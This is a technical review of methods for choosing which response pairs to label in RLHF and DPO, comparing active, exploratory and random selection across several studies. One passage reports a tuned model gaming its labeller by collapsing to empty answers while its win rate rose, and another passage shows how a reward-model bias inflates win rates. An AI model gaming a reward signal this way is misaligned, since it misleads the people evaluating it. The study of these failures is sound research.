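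Another method collected all 77,000 labels in advance, trained its own reward model on them, and used that model to label the policy's new responses over several stages. It reached 2.59, achieving 85% of the online method's gain over offline DPO without further queries to the simulated people. The gap between the two methods was wider when GPT-4 was the judge. On 100 prompts, with ties counted as half, GPT-4 preferred the online model to offline DPO 65% of the time and the reward-model version 57% of the time. Even so, a reward model can get much more out of existing labels than offline DPO does, and an exploratory method needs to outperform that approach.

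Exploratory methods can also benefit from preference labels that a comparison doesn't count. Melikidze and colleagues built their uncertainty estimate on Skywork-Reward-V2, a public 4-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data. Their random baseline could not use this model.

### Nine selection rules on the same responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze and colleagues, compares nine methods of choosing which pair of answers to label. Thirty open-weight models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer about 60,000 prompts, and the method being tested selects two of the thirty answers to each prompt. The labeller, Qwen3-235B, rates both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one. After every 64 prompts, an ensemble of twenty reward heads learns from the new labels.

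Two of the rules are new, and both are designed to pair answers that differ widely in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for each answer and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB scores each possible winner at the top of its plausible range and each possible loser at the bottom, and picks the pair with the widest gap. Two other rules are reference points. MaxMin has the labeller rate all thirty answers and takes the best and worst. DeltaQwen always pairs Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B and uses no labels.

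Melikidze and colleagues used each set of pairs to tune Tulu 3 8B, a supervised fine-tuned model, with DPO. They report the average gain on four benchmarks covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, where the model averages 0.506 before DPO. They also trained a reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the starting score is 0.290.

| Rule | Answers rated per prompt | Winner's rating | Loser's rating | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
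| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

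With the same two ratings per prompt, the large-gap rules gained more than two and a half times as much as random pairs did, and the two established exploratory rules gained at most half as much as random pairs. DPO gained more from between 5,000 and 10,000 large-gap pairs than from 60,000 random ones. DeltaQwen, which used no labels, did best, and it also beat both large-gap rules on the three other sets of prompts that Melikidze and colleagues tried. But much of its lead came from the chat benchmark, and a reward model trained on its pairs performed poorly, perhaps because the same two models wrote every pair.

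The headline figures for the new rules are probably a little high. Melikidze and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the one that did best on the benchmarks, while random selection and MaxMin had no settings to tune. When they reran the new rules with five seeds, the average gains after DPO were 0.114 and 0.101, with a standard deviation of 0.006. At that level of variation, choosing the best of twelve equally good settings would inflate a score by about 0.010. The new rules still clearly beat random pairs after DPO, but on RewardBench 2 the reruns averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random pairs. Different settings may explain part of that drop, because the best settings for DPO and for reward modelling differed.

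The experiment tests rules for choosing among existing answers, so it provides little evidence about on-policy exploration. Tulu 3 8B wrote none of the candidates, and the pool did not change as the model learned. Large quality gaps were also easy to find, because the pool contained models with half a billion parameters alongside some of the strongest open models. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the fifteen largest models, the gain from double reverse Thompson sampling fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest, the gain was 0.090. Responses sampled from a single policy are likely to be closer in quality than those from such a mixed pool, so a rule that looks for large gaps would find fewer of them.

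### Why an informative label can make a poor training pair

In the four-response example used earlier for double Thompson sampling and infomax, the three heads' average rewards are 1.67 for A, 1.33 for B and −1.33 for both C and D. Double Thompson sampling sends A and B to the labeller, infomax sends C and D, and a large-gap rule sends A with either C or D.

If the averages are right and the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula, it prefers A to B 58% of the time and A to C 95% of the time. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair equal weight, so a wrong label cancels a right one. The net push towards A is therefore the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, which is about 0.17 of a full update when the other response is B and about 0.90 when it is C.

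The label on A and B is more useful for training a reward model, although the label on A and C moves the policy in the right direction about five times as strongly. The usual measure of how much one label reveals about the difference between two rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.24 for A and B but only 0.05 for A and C, because the outcome of the second comparison is nearly certain in advance. The label on A and B is therefore about five times as informative.

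Random noise is only part of the problem, since Qwen3-235B gives an answer the same rating every time. Two strong answers also differ mostly in wording, order and length, and DPO trains on those differences as strongly as on ones that matter. Infomax pairs have a further drawback, because if C beats D, DPO makes C more likely even though every head rates C below A and B. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the winners of infomax pairs averaged 3.67, barely above the 3.56 of the losers in random pairs. Infomax pairs still trained a reward model at least as well as random ones.

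The size of the effect depends on the loss. With IPO, the gain was 0.158 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.123 for random pairs. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adjusts for response length, the gains were 0.181 and 0.166. Random pairs with SimPO gained more than carefully chosen pairs with DPO on the chat benchmark, but less on the other three. Double Thompson sampling also did fairly well with IPO, at 0.128. Infomax did badly with all three losses, and with IPO the model could solve almost no school maths problems.

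Accurately ranking responses also doesn't guarantee good training pairs. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for Qwen3-235B, but when Melikidze and colleagues used the Skywork model's scores as labels in early experiments, the tuned models got much worse.

Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem by training the reward model on infomax pairs and the policy on best-against-worst pairs. This probably explains why infomax worked well for them and failed in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where DPO learned directly from the infomax pairs.

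### The control without an uncertainty term

The large-gap rules favor both a large predicted gap in quality and uncertain responses. Separating the effects of these two preferences requires a rule that picks the best and worst responses by the ensemble's average reward and ignores disagreement between heads. Both new rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* build a plausible range for each response by adding and subtracting a multiple of the heads' standard deviation, so setting the multiple to zero would turn either one into this baseline. However, the settings listed in the appendix include only multiples of 1 and 2.

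MaxMin comes close to this control, but it uses the labeller's own ratings of all thirty answers, so it needs fifteen times as many ratings and makes no prediction errors. The other main experiments also lack this control. SEA and the DeepMind best-of-100 study had no best-and-worst baseline, Asghari and colleagues' passive arm sends random pairs to the labeller, and XPO's comparison with a public best-against-worst model did not use equal numbers of responses.

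In the four-response example, the uncertainty term makes no difference, because pairing A with C or D gives the widest gap with or without it. It would matter with a fifth response, E, whose reward had an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2.5 across heads. Best-against-worst selection would not choose E, since C and D have lower averages. DeltaUCB with a multiple of 1 would put E's plausible reward as low as −3.5, below the −2.6 of C and D, and pair it with A. If E turned out to be bad, DPO would get a slightly better training pair, while if it turned out to be good, the comparison would correct a mistake in the reward model that best-against-worst selection might never have exposed.

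How useful the uncertainty term is depends on how often such cases arise. Averaged over the four sets of prompts, MaxMin, which uses the labeller's exact ratings, gained 0.120 after DPO. DeltaUCB gained 0.109 and double reverse Thompson sampling 0.106, using predicted ratings and their uncertainty. Since using the exact ratings added only about 0.01, a good reward model without the uncertainty term might do nearly as well on this pool, where the differences in quality are large and easy to predict. Uncertainty could matter more among twenty responses from one policy, because their average rewards would be closer together and the heads' disagreement would more often change which pair looks best.

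## Active selection against random selection of what to label

The rules in the previous section choose which two of several responses to the same prompt to compare. A developer can also spread labels unevenly across prompts. In active selection, the developer scores every entry in a pool of unlabelled prompts and response pairs, then sends only the top scorers to the labeller. The baseline is to label a random sample from the pool. An early example, *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs* (2023), reports gains of over 13% over its baselines when labels are few, and several later methods also beat random selection. In April 2026, however, Oh and colleagues found that one of the best-known methods usually did no better than random selection, and often did worse.

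### How APL scores a pair

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents Active Preference Learning (APL), a method designed for DPO. Each round starts with a few thousand random prompts. The current policy writes two responses to each, a score ranks the pairs, and GPT-4 labels the top 128. DPO then retrains the policy from its initial weights on all the labels so far.

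One of the two scores APL can use is the entropy of the policy, which measures how unpredictable its answers to a prompt are. To estimate it, APL samples eight answers from the policy and averages −log of their probabilities. Entropy differs from epistemic uncertainty about the labeller. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems would do, even if the labeller has no strong preference among them. The estimate also grows with answer length, because it adds up −log of the probability of every token. If each token has a probability of one half, a 100-token answer scores 69 and a five-token answer scores 3.5.

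The other score is the margin, the gap between the rewards that DPO assigns to the two responses. Suppose tuning has made response A 1,000 times more probable and left B unchanged. With β = 0.2, the value used in these experiments, the margin is 0.2 × log 1,000, or 1.38, so the policy in effect predicts that the labeller will prefer A 80% of the time. APL picks the pairs with the largest margins.

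Muldrew and colleagues argue for labelling pairs on which the model makes a confident prediction, because some of those predictions are wrong and DPO learns most from those. A label that confirms a confident prediction teaches the model little. If the model predicts with probability 0.8 that the labeller will prefer A, DPO scales the update by 0.2 if the labeller prefers A and by 0.8 if the labeller prefers B.

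A pair with no margin always has a scale of 0.5, while the large-margin pair averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, if the policy's 80% predictions are right 80% of the time. Its average would exceed 0.5 only if the policy were wrong about more than half of the pairs on which it is 80% sure. The argument also fits the experiment poorly, because each round retrains from the initial weights, where every pair has a scale of 0.5. The margin rule did find many pairs that the policy got confidently wrong, and these could still help by exposing cases where the earlier labels generalise badly.

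Muldrew and colleagues tested APL with models of about 800 million parameters on two tasks, completing film reviews positively and summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the results on 1,024 test prompts, comparing them with the initial model's outputs for reviews and with human-written summaries for Reddit posts. Win rates are averaged over nine seeds.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
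| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

After the first 128 labels the methods were indistinguishable, because the initial policy equals the reference and every margin is zero. The margin rule then led by one to six points. On summaries, random selection needed 512 labels to match what the margin rule achieved with 256, a label efficiency of roughly two, though standard errors of about one point make that ratio imprecise. Selecting by entropy alone helped little. Adding entropy to the margin helped on reviews but not consistently on summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend the margin alone.

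Active selection saved labels but took more computation. For every 128 labels on the review task, the policy generated 8,000 responses, while random selection needs 256. The tests also stopped at 768 labels, far fewer than the tens of thousands in the experiments in earlier sections.

### Choosing pairs unlike those already labelled

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use a score closer to ensemble disagreement. Their method, APO, represents each response as an embedding from a language model and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. The score of a pair is then

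score = √( zᵀ V⁻¹ z )

where z is the difference between the two embeddings, and V is a matrix that adds up zzᵀ over all the pairs labelled so far, plus a small constant on the diagonal.

In the earlier toy case, with one number for length and one for politeness, suppose the constant is 1 and the labeller has judged 99 pairs, each differing by one unit of length and not at all in politeness. V then has 100 in the length position and 1 in the politeness position. A new pair that differs by one unit of length scores 0.1 and one that differs by one unit of politeness scores 1, so APO picks the second. The formula doesn't use the labels, so a team could choose all the pairs before collecting any judgements.

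Das and colleagues also prove that random selection can fail. In their example, the labeller's preferences depend on the same feature for all but one of N prompts, and on the remaining prompt they depend partly on another feature. A team that labels far fewer than N prompts at random will almost certainly miss that prompt, and the learned reward will then favour the wrong answer there. The result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. With 100,000 prompts, the mistake lowers the reward by 11.5 units on that one prompt, but by only about 0.0001 averaged over all of them. That may matter if the prompt is a dangerous request, but a win rate would not reveal it.

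In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film reviews written with GPT-2. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, predicted held-out labels better than one trained on 40% chosen at random. Das and colleagues then tuned policies by reinforcement learning, and the policy based on 500 labelled pairs chosen by APO beat the one based on 2,000 chosen at random by 60 to 40.

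The second experiment used Gemma-2B, Anthropic's public dialogue data and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. With 2,000 labels each, APO again won 60 to 40. But Das and colleagues had built the training pool to make selection matter. Close calls, where the judge's scores for the two responses differed by less than one point, made up about 43% of the available pairs but 56% of the pool. Clear-cut pairs, with a gap above three points, fell from 19% to 12.5%. They say that random selection is more likely to do badly in such a pool, so APO's lead might have been smaller in an ordinary one.

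*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) keeps nearly the same score but changes how the reward model learns. The theoretical version of APO refits the reward model to all past labels each time a new one arrives. One-pass reward modelling instead updates the weights once per batch and then discards the labels, keeping a running matrix that summarises the information from them. It matched passive learning with 21% of the labels (6,400 actively chosen UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 30,000 random ones).

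The results with 6,400 labels for every method make that figure less impressive. They are reward model accuracies averaged over five runs, and the reward model is a small trained layer on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Selection | Reward-model training | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Refitting | 69.51 | 4,876 |
| APO-style | Refitting | 69.82 | 4,982 |
| Random | One-pass | 68.97 | 1,456 |
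| APO-style | One-pass | 70.43 | 1,489 |

Random selection with 6,400 labels was within a point of the best method. When accuracy barely changes with more labels, almost any method can match the accuracy of 30,000 labels with 6,400. Active selection improved accuracy over random selection by 0.3 points with refitting and 1.5 points with one-pass training, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. The threefold speed-up came from one-pass training, since random selection gained it too. Li and colleagues did not tune a policy with the actively trained reward model in this test, so they did not measure a win rate.

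### ActiveDPO and the gradient of the policy

APO measures novelty with a fixed embedding, which doesn't reflect what the policy has learned. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the embedding with the gradient of each response's DPO reward, which lists how much that reward would change if each of the policy's weights changed slightly. The rest of the formula is the same. A pair scores highly if training on it would push the weights in a direction that earlier pairs have not.

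Gradients for a whole language model are too large to store for thousands of pairs, so ActiveDPO uses only the gradients of the LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights that developers often train in place of the full model. It compresses these gradients to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. It also scales them all to the same size, since long responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones.

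Lin and colleagues compared ActiveDPO with other selection methods on Reddit summaries and long-form question answering, using Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and each method chose 50. A public reward model trained on human preferences labelled the chosen pairs and later scored the tuned policy on 100 prompts. ActiveDPO generally reached the highest average reward, but on Llama-2-7B its lead on one task had disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. The comparison with APO is uneven because their version of APO did not regenerate responses as the policy improved.

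APL did well on Gemma-2B but ended below random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that labeling pairs with large margins exposes mistakes early in training, when the reward estimate is poor, but that later most of the confident predictions are right and the model learns little from the labels. This agrees with the 0.32 average in the worked example. Their account cannot explain why APL did well in the first round on Llama-2, though, because all the margins were still zero when it chose the pairs for that round.

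Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for nearly the opposite of APL's rule. What matters, in their view, is whether the data already settle which response is better. Take three invented pairs, each with an estimated reward gap and a margin of error:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 3.0 | ±0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
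| Q | 2.0 | ±1.8 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| R | 0.2 | ±0.9 | −0.7 to 1.1 |

APL would label P, which has the biggest gap, and APO would label Q, which has the widest range. Zhao and Jun would label R, the only pair whose winner is still in doubt. On Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons, their rule produced a more accurate reward model than random selection or APO did. They leave open how much a better reward model improves the policy. This question matters because, as the previous section explains, pairs that are useful for training a reward model can be poor DPO data.

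These studies found that other ways of choosing pairs to label can outperform random selection, but they differ on which pairs to choose. On two existing human-labelled datasets, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than with random selection. These results do not establish that active selection would help a developer tuning a recent model.

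### Random selection on newer models

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with APL in online DPO on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on examples of good answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following set, with 10,000 examples from each.

The labellers ranged widely in quality. DeBERTa-v3-large is an old, weak reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a strong one, and Beaver-7B scores safety. The other three are different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. The labeller used in training also judged the final win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. As a check, Oh and colleagues measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Every result is an average over three seeds.

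The experiment covered 27 combinations of task, labeller and model. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 and APL in 10. The table shows all six combinations with a GPT-5 labeller and three in which one method collapsed.

| Task | Labeller | Model | Random: win rate | APL: win rate | Random: accuracy change | APL: accuracy change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
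| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 49.1 | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
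| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

With the GPT-5 labellers, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. The largest gap, on Qwen3-1.7B, was far larger than the variation between seeds, which was about one point for each method. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO left the model about as good as before with APL and improved it only slightly with random selection, so these three runs had little gain for any selection rule to build on. With Skywork as the labeller, the two methods were usually close on harmlessness, but random selection led by 20 points on helpfulness on Llama-3.2-3B.

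### Collapsed runs and empty answers

APL's lead over random selection was largest where random selection did badly. On harmlessness with Gemma-2B, random selection lost about 10 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy with Beaver and DeBERTa, while APL lost almost nothing. Oh and colleagues conclude that APL may reduce variance in fragile settings.

The full results make that conclusion less secure. Six of the 27 average accuracy changes for random selection were losses of more than nine points, compared with three of 27 for APL. In each case, the spread between seeds is consistent with one run losing around 30 points while the other two changed little. If so, six of 81 runs collapsed under random selection and three of 81 under APL, a difference that chance could easily produce. All three apparent collapses on harmlessness occurred under random selection, but the two methods had equal numbers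 on UltraFeedback. APL led in win rate by more than five points in five settings, and random selection appears to have had a collapsed run in each of them.

Win rate can be badly misleading. In a run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver labeller, the average length of the model's answers fell from 206 characters at the start to 59 by step 200, when ten of the sixteen sampled answers were empty. From step 500 every sampled answer was empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%. Beaver probably scored the empty answers above the starting model's answers because it scores safety, and an empty answer contains nothing unsafe. In another example, a Llama model tuned with DeBERTa's labels responded to a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election.

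The APL, APO and ActiveDPO experiments scored their policies by win rate or reward, without a benchmark check that could expose such failures. A gain of a few points in win rate is therefore weaker evidence of a better model than it seems, though their models did not necessarily collapse.

### How closely the test matched the original APL

Oh and colleagues first keep the prompts with the highest entropy and then, among those, the pairs with the largest margins. Muldrew and colleagues tested this combined rule but recommended the margin-only rule. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the combined rule also beat random selection in the 2024 experiments.

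The training schedule differed more. The 2024 version restarted from the initial model each round and trained for 50 to 70 epochs on all the labels. The 2026 version keeps updating the same policy and uses each sample for only four updates, so the policy has less time to learn from pairs it gets confidently wrong, and a run of unusual pairs can skew it before ordinary ones arrive. Muldrew and colleagues reported only provisional results for their own online version. The 2026 study is therefore good evidence about the combined rule in online DPO, but weaker evidence about the slower method that produced the original gains.

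It is less clear whether both arms generated the same number of responses. The paper describes the generation budgets as matched, and its algorithm generates the same number of candidates per prompt in both arms. But the paper also lists generating a candidate pool as extra computation for APL, and it never gives the number of candidates. One cycle of labelling and training took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with APL. Scoring a finished response normally takes much less computation than generating it, so this twentyfold gap suggests that APL generated many more responses. If so, the negative result is stronger, because APL lost despite having more responses to choose from.

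### Do strong pretrained models leave nothing to select?

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the quality of modern pretraining. They argue that pretraining already gives models most of the knowledge they need, so DPO mainly adjusts their style, and almost any pair of their responses provides a useful signal. Selecting pairs then adds work without adding information.

Liu and colleagues found that APL's savings shrank as models got larger, and Lin and colleagues saw a similar trend across methods.

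APL clearly lost to random selection with all the GPT-5 labellers, so its choices must have been worse than average. If every pair had been about equally informative, the two methods would have tied. One possible reason is that the entropy step favours prompts with long, open-ended answers, so the policy trains on an unrepresentative set of prompts and is then tested on ordinary ones. The margin step may also add pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Oh and colleagues did not test either possibility or measure how varied the candidate responses were.

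Other experiments suggest that the problem lies with the selection rule. Lin and colleagues gave each DPO rule the same pretrained model (Llama-2-7B), the same number of labels and the same kind of candidate pool. APL did worse than random selection and ActiveDPO did better. In *AERO*, SEA achieved its roughly fourfold saving on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is newer than Llama-2 and larger than any model that Oh and colleagues used. Better selection may not explain all of that saving, but there was clearly room for improvement on a model with strong pretraining.

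A direct test would vary the strength of the starting model while keeping the selection rule, labeller and budget fixed, and would include an ensemble. Oh and colleagues did not vary the starting model's strength in this way or include an ensemble. They acknowledge that they tried one selection rule, two sources of prompts and no model above 7 billion parameters, and that larger models could behave differently in either direction. APL also lacks the signal that the ensemble methods depend on. Its entropy score measures how varied the policy's answers are, and its margin score measures how confident the policy is, so neither distinguishes a preference the model could learn from more labels from one that is noisy.

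The extra computing time is a separate objection, and how much it matters depends on whether people or a reward model supply the labels. Suppose a cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in these experiments, and the GPU costs $4 an hour. APL's extra 172 seconds then cost about 19 cents per cycle, or 0.3 cents per label. If people label the pairs at $1 each, selection would pay for itself by making one label in 300 unnecessary. If a reward model labels them for almost nothing, the same 19 cents would buy far more random labels than APL could save.

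## Labels from people, reward models and AI judges

Software supplied the labels in most of the experiments described so far. The table sorts eleven of the main studies by what labelled the pairs and what scored the result. Some reward models always pick the response with the higher score, while others pick the winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

| Study | Labeller | What scored the result | Labeller also scored? |
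| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model, winner drawn at random | The same reward model | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model, winner drawn at random | The same reward model | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (SEA) | Reward model, higher score wins | The same reward model | Yes |
| *AERO* | Reward model, higher score wins | The same reward model, plus benchmarks | Yes |
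| Lin and colleagues (ActiveDPO) | Reward model | The same reward model | Yes |
| Muldrew and colleagues (APL) | AI judge | The same AI judge | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward model or AI judge, depending on the run | The same model, plus benchmarks | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues (XPO, 2024) | Reward model | Benchmarks | No |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | Benchmarks | No |
| Melo and colleagues (BAL-PM) | People, in existing datasets | Held-out human labels | No |
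| Zhao and Jun | People, in an existing dataset | Held-out human labels and two reward models | No |

Only the last two used labels from people, and neither tuned a language model.

### When the labeller also scores the result

When the labeller also judges the tuned model's responses, the win rate shows how quickly a method learns that labeller's preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) chose this design in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to compare ways of generating candidate responses. They argue that even an imperfect judge then shows which candidates make a preference learnable. That is reasonable for their question, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the tuned model.

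Suppose a reward model adds one point to any answer with bullet points, while people don't care either way. A policy that learns to add bullets to otherwise unchanged answers wins 73% of comparisons according to the reward model and 50% according to people. If an exploratory method learns to do this after 5,000 labels and a passive one after 20,000, the exploratory method counts as four times as label-efficient, even though people don't prefer its answers. Sampling labels from the reward model's probabilities doesn't help, because the bulleted answer still wins 73% of the time. Oh and colleagues found that a policy can win more than 70% of comparisons while its accuracy on standard benchmarks falls by more than ten points.

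Scoring with a model that did not supply the labels makes this less likely. Zhao and Jun trained reward models on human labels, used each one to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the picks with two other reward models. Their selection rule scored higher than all five baselines with both scorers, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

### BAL-PM and later work on human labels

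Researchers can test a selection rule on human preferences without hiring annotators. They take a large dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal only those for the pairs the rule picks. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried this with an ensemble of reward models, and picking the pairs the models disagreed on did no better than picking at random. In June 2024, Melo and colleagues proposed BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling) to improve on that result.

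They attributed this to redundancy. Labelling teams work in batches, and a rule that scores every pair once and takes the top few hundred tends to pick near-copies of the same comparison. Near-copies were common in their main dataset, which had about 93,000 labelled pairs of Reddit summaries from only about 14,000 posts. With the plain disagreement rule, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

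BAL-PM therefore adds a second term to the score:

score = disagreement + w × (log D − ψ(n + 1)/d)

Disagreement is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The subtraction is meant to remove label noise. In the earlier sentiment example, four reward models that all predict 0.5 have a disagreement of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, while four that predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 have a disagreement of 0.69 − 0.41 = 0.28.

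The bracket is larger for prompts unlike those already labelled. D is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the dataset, and n is the number of labelled prompts no further away than that neighbour. The length of the embedding is d, ψ is a standard function that grows roughly like a logarithm, and w is the weight of the whole term. A prompt in a sparse region has a large D. A prompt's score falls whenever the rule picks one of its neighbours, even within the same batch.

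Melo and colleagues trained small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model and measured how well they predicted held-out human labels. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts (a factor of about 1.5) and 68% fewer on news articles (about 3.1), which were not in the training data. Selecting by disagreement alone again did no better than random selection on Reddit posts. BAL-PM still saved 31% to 33% of labels with frozen models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, which is evidence against the idea that selection doesn't help when the model is strongly pretrained.

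That evidence covers only reward models. Melo and colleagues left policy tuning to later work, and pairs that train a good reward model can be poor data for DPO. Melo and colleagues also warn that the second term could favour nonsensical prompts if the embeddings of those prompts are widely scattered.

Later studies have not closed the gap. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports higher test accuracy with few labels but leaves full policy tuning with human raters to future work. Zhao and Jun trained only a reward model in their tests on Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons. Existing datasets are of limited use for policy tuning because the policy changes during training and produces responses that nobody has labelled.

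### No published test with live raters

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing an exploratory method with a passive baseline in which live raters labelled the pairs for both. Cost is probably part of the reason. Each run generates its own responses, so runs can't share labels. Two methods with three seeds each and 20,000 labels per run would need 120,000 labels, or $120,000 at a dollar each.

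Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built at Meta, contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in five countries. People chose among four responses. In the first turn of each conversation, three came from a single request for responses that represent diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The dataset is the closest thing to exploration with live raters because the candidates varied by design, but no rule estimated which comparison would be most informative.

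The case for doing this came from a survey of 15,000 people, who chose among responses written to reflect different values. Twenty-one language models answered the same everyday prompts, and their English answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included a response that reflected traditional values. Asking for diverse responses raised this to 60%. So for some widely held preferences, passive sampling rarely produces a matching response for raters to choose.

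The comparison with ordinary sampling, however, used a GPT-4o judge instead of the raters. The judge was instructed to favour one set of values at a time, and it both labelled the pairs and scored the results. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples won close to half their comparisons with the original model, while those fine-tuned on the varied samples won about 70% to 90%. This shows that a policy can learn from the varied responses, but not how many human labels the variety would save.

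### How often people and AI judges agree

The usual reference point for chat dates from 2023. *MindTailor* (2026) cites it as about 63% agreement between two people when ties count as an answer and 81% when neither calls a tie. Melo and colleagues give a range of 60% to 75% for preference datasets. No large measurement for everyday chat from 2025 or 2026 turned up, but several smaller studies cover particular tasks:

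- *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive.
- *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with three experts on 100 samples.
- *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care, with three raters each.
- *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared suggestions for improving user interfaces.
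- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a response broke a given rule, which is a more clear-cut question than a preference.

Some of them report κ (kappa), which corrects agreement for chance. A value of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | People with one another | AI judge with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 72.0% |
| Research assistance | Not reported here | 75.3% (κ 0.44) |
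| Dementia-care dialogue | κ 0.52 | 81.3% (κ 0.64) |
| Interface improvements | κ 0.72 | κ 0.59 |
| Rule violations | 88.9% (κ 0.76) | 86.7% (κ 0.71) |

The AI judges in the first and third rows seem to agree with people more than people agree with one another, but those studies compared the judge with the majority of several raters, which is less noisy than one rater. Suppose 70% of people prefer A on every pair. A judge that always picks A would match the majority of three people 78% of the time simply by being consistent, while two people would agree with each other 58% of the time.

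AI judges may also share biases, which would make a second AI judge a weaker check on the first than a person would be. In *MindTailor*, pairs of AI judges agreed 82% to 91% of the time without ties, compared with 81% for people, although the tasks differed.

Agreement also varies widely between pairs, which an average doesn't show. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40% to 100%.

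### How noise makes close pairs expensive

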